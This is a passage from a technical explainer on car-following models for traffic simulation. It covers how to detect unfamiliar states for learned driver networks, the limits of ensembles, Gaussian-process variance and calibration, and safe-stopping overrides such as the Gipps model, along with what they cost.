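The car's own controller mainly needs to follow safely. Zhu and colleagues point out that people don't drive optimally and that passengers may not want a car that drives as they do. Some resemblance to human driving still helps, because other drivers can predict a familiar style more easily. But there is no reason to copy late braking, and a hand-written reward is a sensible way to avoid it.

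A model of a safe driver is unsuitable for studying traffic jams or predicting what a nearby driver will do next. Traffic jam studies need simulated drivers who amplify disturbances about as much as people do, and predictions about a particular driver depend on that driver's habits, good or bad. In tests of automated vehicles, the surrounding drivers should also tailgate, hesitate and sometimes brake too late, as often as real drivers do, because otherwise the test is easier than driving on a real road.

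A simulation can include both drivers that learn by copying and drivers that learn by trial. *CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024) models human drivers with imitation learning at close range and random sampling at larger headways, and uses reinforcement learning for the robot vehicles that share the road with them.

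## Recognising unfamiliar states and limiting the damage in use

Even if a modeller fills the gaps in the training data carefully, a network in use will eventually encounter a state that nobody recorded. It will still output an acceleration, with no sign that the value is little better than a guess. Software around the network can warn that a state is unfamiliar, and can take over the braking when the network's output is dangerous. These functions are separate because an unfamiliar state, such as a 200 m gap on an empty road, may be harmless, and dangerous behaviour such as tailgating may appear in the training data.

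### Distance to the nearest recorded states

The simplest detector measures how far the current state is from the training data. Since metres and metres per second are not comparable, the modeller divides each difference by the standard deviation σ of that variable in the recordings:

distance = √( ((s − sᵢ) / σ_s)² + ((v − vᵢ) / σ_v)² + ((Δv − Δvᵢ) / σ_Δv)² )

The subscript *i* marks a recorded state, and the score is the smallest distance over all recorded states. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 m for gap, 5 m/s for speed and 1 m/s for closing speed. A state that differs from its nearest neighbour only by 10 m of gap scores 0.67, and one that differs only by 4 m/s of closing speed scores 4. Without the scaling, the difference in gap would score higher than the difference in closing speed. A reasonable alarm threshold is the score that 99% of states from held-out drivers stay below.

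If a detector measures the distance to the nearest recorded state, one odd recording can make a whole region look familiar. Measuring the distance to the twentieth-nearest driver instead avoids this and also makes the detector respond when there are too few samples.

The detector can only use the variables it receives. As in the coverage audit, a follower travelling at 20 m/s, 22 m behind a leader at the same speed, looks ordinary even if the leader has just begun to brake at 6 m/s². If the recordings contain only closing speeds near zero and the threshold is 3, the alarm comes half a second after the braking begins, when the closing speed reaches 3 m/s. Adding the leader's acceleration as a fourth variable would shorten the delay, but acceleration data are noisy.

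### Disagreement among several networks

Another detector uses several networks, trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. They agree where the data constrain them and often diverge elsewhere. If each network predicts both a mean acceleration and a variance, the total variance has two parts, as *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) shows:

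total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

The first part of the variance describes how much drivers vary, and the second how much the networks disagree. Only the second is a reason to distrust the networks. If half of the drivers in a familiar state brake at 2 m/s² and half do not brake, the first part should be about 1 m²/s⁴ and the second close to zero. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) makes the same distinction between unpredictable drivers and unseen traffic scenarios.

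The following predictions from five networks are invented, but they show how the method works and how it fails.

| State | Predicted accelerations (m/s²) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar braking | −2.9, −3.1, −3.0, −3.2, −2.8 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar, networks diverge | 0, −0.5, −4.0, −1.0, −2.5 | 1.46 |
| Unfamiliar, networks agree | 0, −0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.06 |

In the last row, all five networks were trained on steady following and barely respond to a leader who brakes hard. Their predictions agree more closely than in the familiar state, so they look more certain. This is quite possible because the networks share their recordings, architecture and training loss. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), which uses an ensemble to estimate the distance ahead from camera images, calls the resulting variance only a heuristic measure. Mixing architectures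 makes a shared mistake less likely but can't rule it out.

A version that needs less computation keeps dropout switched on after training and runs one network many times. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, applied both methods to highD, predicting five seconds of movement from three seconds of history. Their networks predict accelerations and turning rates, and equations of motion convert these into positions. If two networks' predicted accelerations differ by 0.5 m/s² for five seconds, their predicted positions end up about 6 m apart.

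The ensemble also predicted paths more accurately than the original single network. But Chugh and Dorn draw a new random part of the acceleration at every time step, so their method may understate how much driving varies when a driver stays distracted for several seconds.

### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process, which earlier served to blend the IDM with recorded behaviour, calculates a variance along with each prediction:

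variance = σ² − kᵀ × (K + σₙ² × I)⁻¹ × k

Here σ² is the variance far from all data, **k** lists the covariances between the new state and each recorded state, K lists the covariances between the recorded states themselves, σₙ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. With a single noise-free recording at distance *r*, the formula reduces to σ² × (1 − exp(−r² / θ²)), where θ is the length scale. The variance is 22% of its maximum at a distance of half a length scale, 63% at one and 98% at two.

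The warning therefore depends on θ. In calm traffic, acceleration may change so gradually with closing speed that the fitted θ is 10 m/s. If the fastest recorded approach had a closing speed of 3 m/s, a new one at 8 m/s is only half a length scale away and looks fairly familiar. The formula also contains no recorded accelerations, so once θ and the two variances are fixed, it gives the same variance for three drivers who reacted to an emergency in completely different ways as for three who reacted identically.

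Even an accurate variance is a poor guide to rare events if the distribution has the wrong shape. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) found that Gaussian models of human driving might be valid for events with a probability of at least 1%, but were highly inaccurate for rarer ones. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) uses the variance of a human-driver model to widen an automated vehicle's safe distance, but explicitly does not claim that this formally guarantees safety.

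Some Gaussian processes in car-following models do not measure how unfamiliar a state is. The one in *When Context Is Not Enough* compares moments in time instead of states, and Zhang and colleagues leave explicit modelling of the uncertainty from limited data to future work.

### Why calibration does not solve the problem

Chugh and Dorn also use conformal prediction to correct the size of their uncertainty regions. The basic idea is to measure how many predicted standard deviations each real position was from its prediction in a set of held-out recordings. If 90% of the positions were within 2.5 standard deviations, the method extends future regions that far from the prediction.

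*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* states that the guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. In effect, they must come from the same kind of traffic, and an unfamiliar state breaks that condition. The guarantee also holds only on average, so if one moment in a thousand is an emergency, the regions can miss the position in every emergency and still contain 90% of all positions.

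### A generative model guided by a formula

Zhaobin Mo and Xuan Di developed an uncertainty method for car-following in 2022. Di, Jin and colleagues (2022) describe a version called DoubleGAN in *Driving behavioral learning leveraging sensing information from Innovation Hub*. A generator network takes a state and random noise and outputs one possible acceleration, so repeated runs on the same state give a distribution. One discriminator compares the generator's output with recorded accelerations. For states without recordings, a second discriminator compares the output with accelerations from a car-following formula that also includes randomness. An extra loss term matches the mean and standard deviation of the generator's output to those of the formula, which made training converge much faster.

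When DoubleGAN was trained on 500 samples from US 101, its predicted distributions mostly overlapped the recorded ones at four randomly chosen data points. This is some evidence that it captures variation among drivers in recorded traffic. At unrecorded states, however, the generator learns the formula's spread. If the formula gives nearly the same braking every time, the generator will too, however unfamiliar the state. DoubleGAN is therefore better suited to producing varied simulated drivers than to identifying when they are unreliable.

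### Checking whether the car could still stop

Because every detector can miss a dangerous state, it makes sense to add a check that doesn't depend on the training data. The usual one assumes that the leader brakes to a standstill and calculates the gap the follower needs:

required gap = s₀ + v × τ + v² / (2 × b) − v_l² / (2 × b_l)

The follower, at speed v, travels v × τ during the reaction time τ, then v² / (2 × b) while braking to a stop at rate b. The leader, at speed v_l and braking at rate b_l, travels v_l² / (2 × b_l) before it stops. The software overrides the network whenever the actual gap is smaller than the required gap. The table gives the required gap for a follower at 20 m/s and a standstill gap s₀ of 2 m.

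| Assumptions | Leader at 20 m/s | Leader at 15 m/s | Leader standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction 1 s, both brake at 6 m/s² | 22 m | 36.6 m | 55.3 m |
| Reaction 0.3 s, both brake at 6 m/s² | 8 m | 22.6 m | 41.3 m |
| Reaction 1 s, follower 4 m/s², leader 6 m/s² | 38.7 m | 53.3 m | 72 m |

Without the override, the earlier network that always outputs zero, starting 22 m behind a leader that brakes at 6 m/s², hits the leader after 2.7 seconds. With an assumed reaction time of 0.3 s, roughly the delay of a car's brakes, the override triggers after 0.7 seconds, when the leader has slowed to 15.8 m/s and the actual and required gaps are both 20.5 m. The brakes take effect 0.3 seconds later, and the car stops 2 m behind the leader. With an assumed reaction time of 1 s, the override triggers as soon as the leader starts to slow, and the car stops about 16 m behind.

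The assumed braking rates matter even more than the reaction time. *Safe and Efficient Manoeuvring for Emergency Vehicles in Autonomous Traffic* (2022) lists a minimum braking rate of 1 m/s², a maximum of 2.5 m/s² and a response time of 0.1 s. If the follower brakes at the minimum and the leader at the maximum, two cars at 20 m/s need more than 120 m between them. If the formula instead assumes that the follower brakes harder than the leader, the required gap can be negative, because the formula compares only final positions. The cars could then touch before they stop, so the follower's assumed rate should not exceed the leader's.

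### Combining the Gipps model with a network

The Gipps model rests on the same reasoning. Its driver must still be able to stop safely if the leader makes an emergency stop, as *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) puts it. The model solves this condition for the follower's next speed. In the form printed in *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai*, the safe speed is

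−b × τ + √( b² × τ² + b × [2 × (s − s₀) − v × τ + v_l² / b_l] )

The driver chooses this safe speed or the open-road speed, whichever is lower. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a 22 m gap, the values in the table's first row give a safe speed of 17.6 m/s. The gap just passes the check, but the model still slows the following car because Gipps added a buffer of half a reaction time.

In 2018 Yang and colleagues combined this model with a neural network and, separately, with a random forest. According to Mo and colleagues, Yang's group trained the two parts independently, then blended their outputs, choosing the weights so that the predicted trajectories avoided collisions. If the weights did not adapt to the danger, blending could weaken the Gipps model's braking. For example, if the network does not brake, the Gipps model brakes at 6 m/s² and each has a weight of one half, the car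 brakes at 3 m/s², too little for the emergency stop that requires 3.6 m/s².

*A Safety Control Method of Car-Following Trajectory Planning Based on LSTM* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes software that simulates, at every time step, how an LSTM would follow if the leader braked to a standstill. If the simulated cars collide, a Gipps-type formula without a reaction time takes over and brakes just hard enough to avoid contact. The check tests the network's own response, so a short gap alone does not trigger the formula.

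The researchers trained the LSTM on NGSIM data and also tested it on a drone recording of another road. Alone, the LSTM collided in 108 of 1,029 NGSIM trajectories (10.5%) and 75 of 625 drone trajectories (12%). With the handover, it had no collisions in either set.

That result depends partly on the leaders braking gently. Calibration set the leader's assumed braking at 3.2 m/s² for NGSIM and 3.6 m/s² for the drone data. If a leader 22 m ahead of a follower at 20 m/s actually brakes at 6 m/s², the formula with the NGSIM value first brakes at only 2.4 m/s², then has to increase this to about 5 m/s². It still avoids contact if the brakes respond instantly, but with no margin. In separate tests with leaders braking at 3 to 6 m/s², Chen, Bai and colleagues recorded no collisions, and the formula was in control for 47 to 58 of 180 time steps.

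*EnsembleFollower* replaces the fixed rule with an upper level, trained by reinforcement learning, that combines several car-following models. This improved accuracy in reproducing human behaviour on highD. But after training on highD, the upper level may combine the models badly in states that highD lacks, so it can't replace the stopping check.

### Switching by distance in CARL

CARL also switches between two sources of acceleration, but Poudel and colleagues use the switch to disturb simulated traffic as real drivers do. They gave each human-driven car 10 to 30 acceleration disturbances per six minutes. When the car ahead is less than 5 m away, a cloned network with 801 parameters, trained on 172,000 accelerations recorded on a motorway, supplies the acceleration. At larger distances, the program draws a value uniformly at random between −3 and 3 m/s². Stronger disturbances tend to be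 shorter, as in the recordings.

This is almost the reverse of a safety fallback, because the network controls the car at the shortest gaps, where mistakes are most dangerous. The switch also doesn't detect unfamiliar states, since a 5 m gap that is ordinary in a jam at 2 m/s is extraordinary at 25 m/s. Above the threshold, the random draw ignores closing speed, so a car closing fast on a slow leader is as likely to speed up as to brake. A third of the draws also exceed 2 m/s² in magnitude, although strong accelerations were less frequent in the recordings. CARL adds variety to a test of automated vehicles, but it doesn't supply missing human responses to emergencies.

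### What an override costs

In a vehicle, an override can prevent a crash, which usually justifies some loss of comfort or time. Chen, Bai and colleagues warn that switching can cause sudden accelerations. In their line of nine followers, average speed fell by only 0.8%. Performance can suffer more when uncertainty triggers the fallback. *Centaur* (2025), a study of complete driving systems, found that such fallbacks markedly lowered the driving score. Detectors that identified more failures lowered the score further because the fallback trajectories were so conservative.

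The fallback also has to start in time. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m behind a stationary car, must brake at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting it. Ordinary tyres cannot provide that much braking, whichever formula the fallback uses. *Argus* (2025) describes the IDM as of limited use for hazard mitigation, despite its record in modelling ordinary traffic.

In a simulator meant to reproduce human traffic, the same override can distort the results. *To Lane or Not to Lane?* (2020) uses one in a traffic simulator whose vehicles follow the Gipps model but brake hard when about to collide. If a simulator overrides a neural network in this way without reporting it, a model that would crash in 10.5% of runs appears to crash in none. Frequent handovers to a formula also make the traffic more uniform because, as Rahmani and colleagues note, rule-based models reproduce the variability of individual drivers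 poorly.

The handover also removes near misses. It raised the average time to collision in the line of nine followers by 42%, counting only moments when it was below ten seconds. In a model of human drivers, this increase is an error unless the recorded drivers were equally cautious. A check with a one-second reaction time would also override every driver who keeps a 15 m gap at 20 m/s, which would remove tailgaters from a safety test.

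A modeller should first run the simulation without an override and report any collisions. If long simulations need an override to keep running, one with a short reaction time interferes less with close following than one with a longer reaction time. Logging the state each time the override acts shows how many failures it hid and in which situations the network needs more data.
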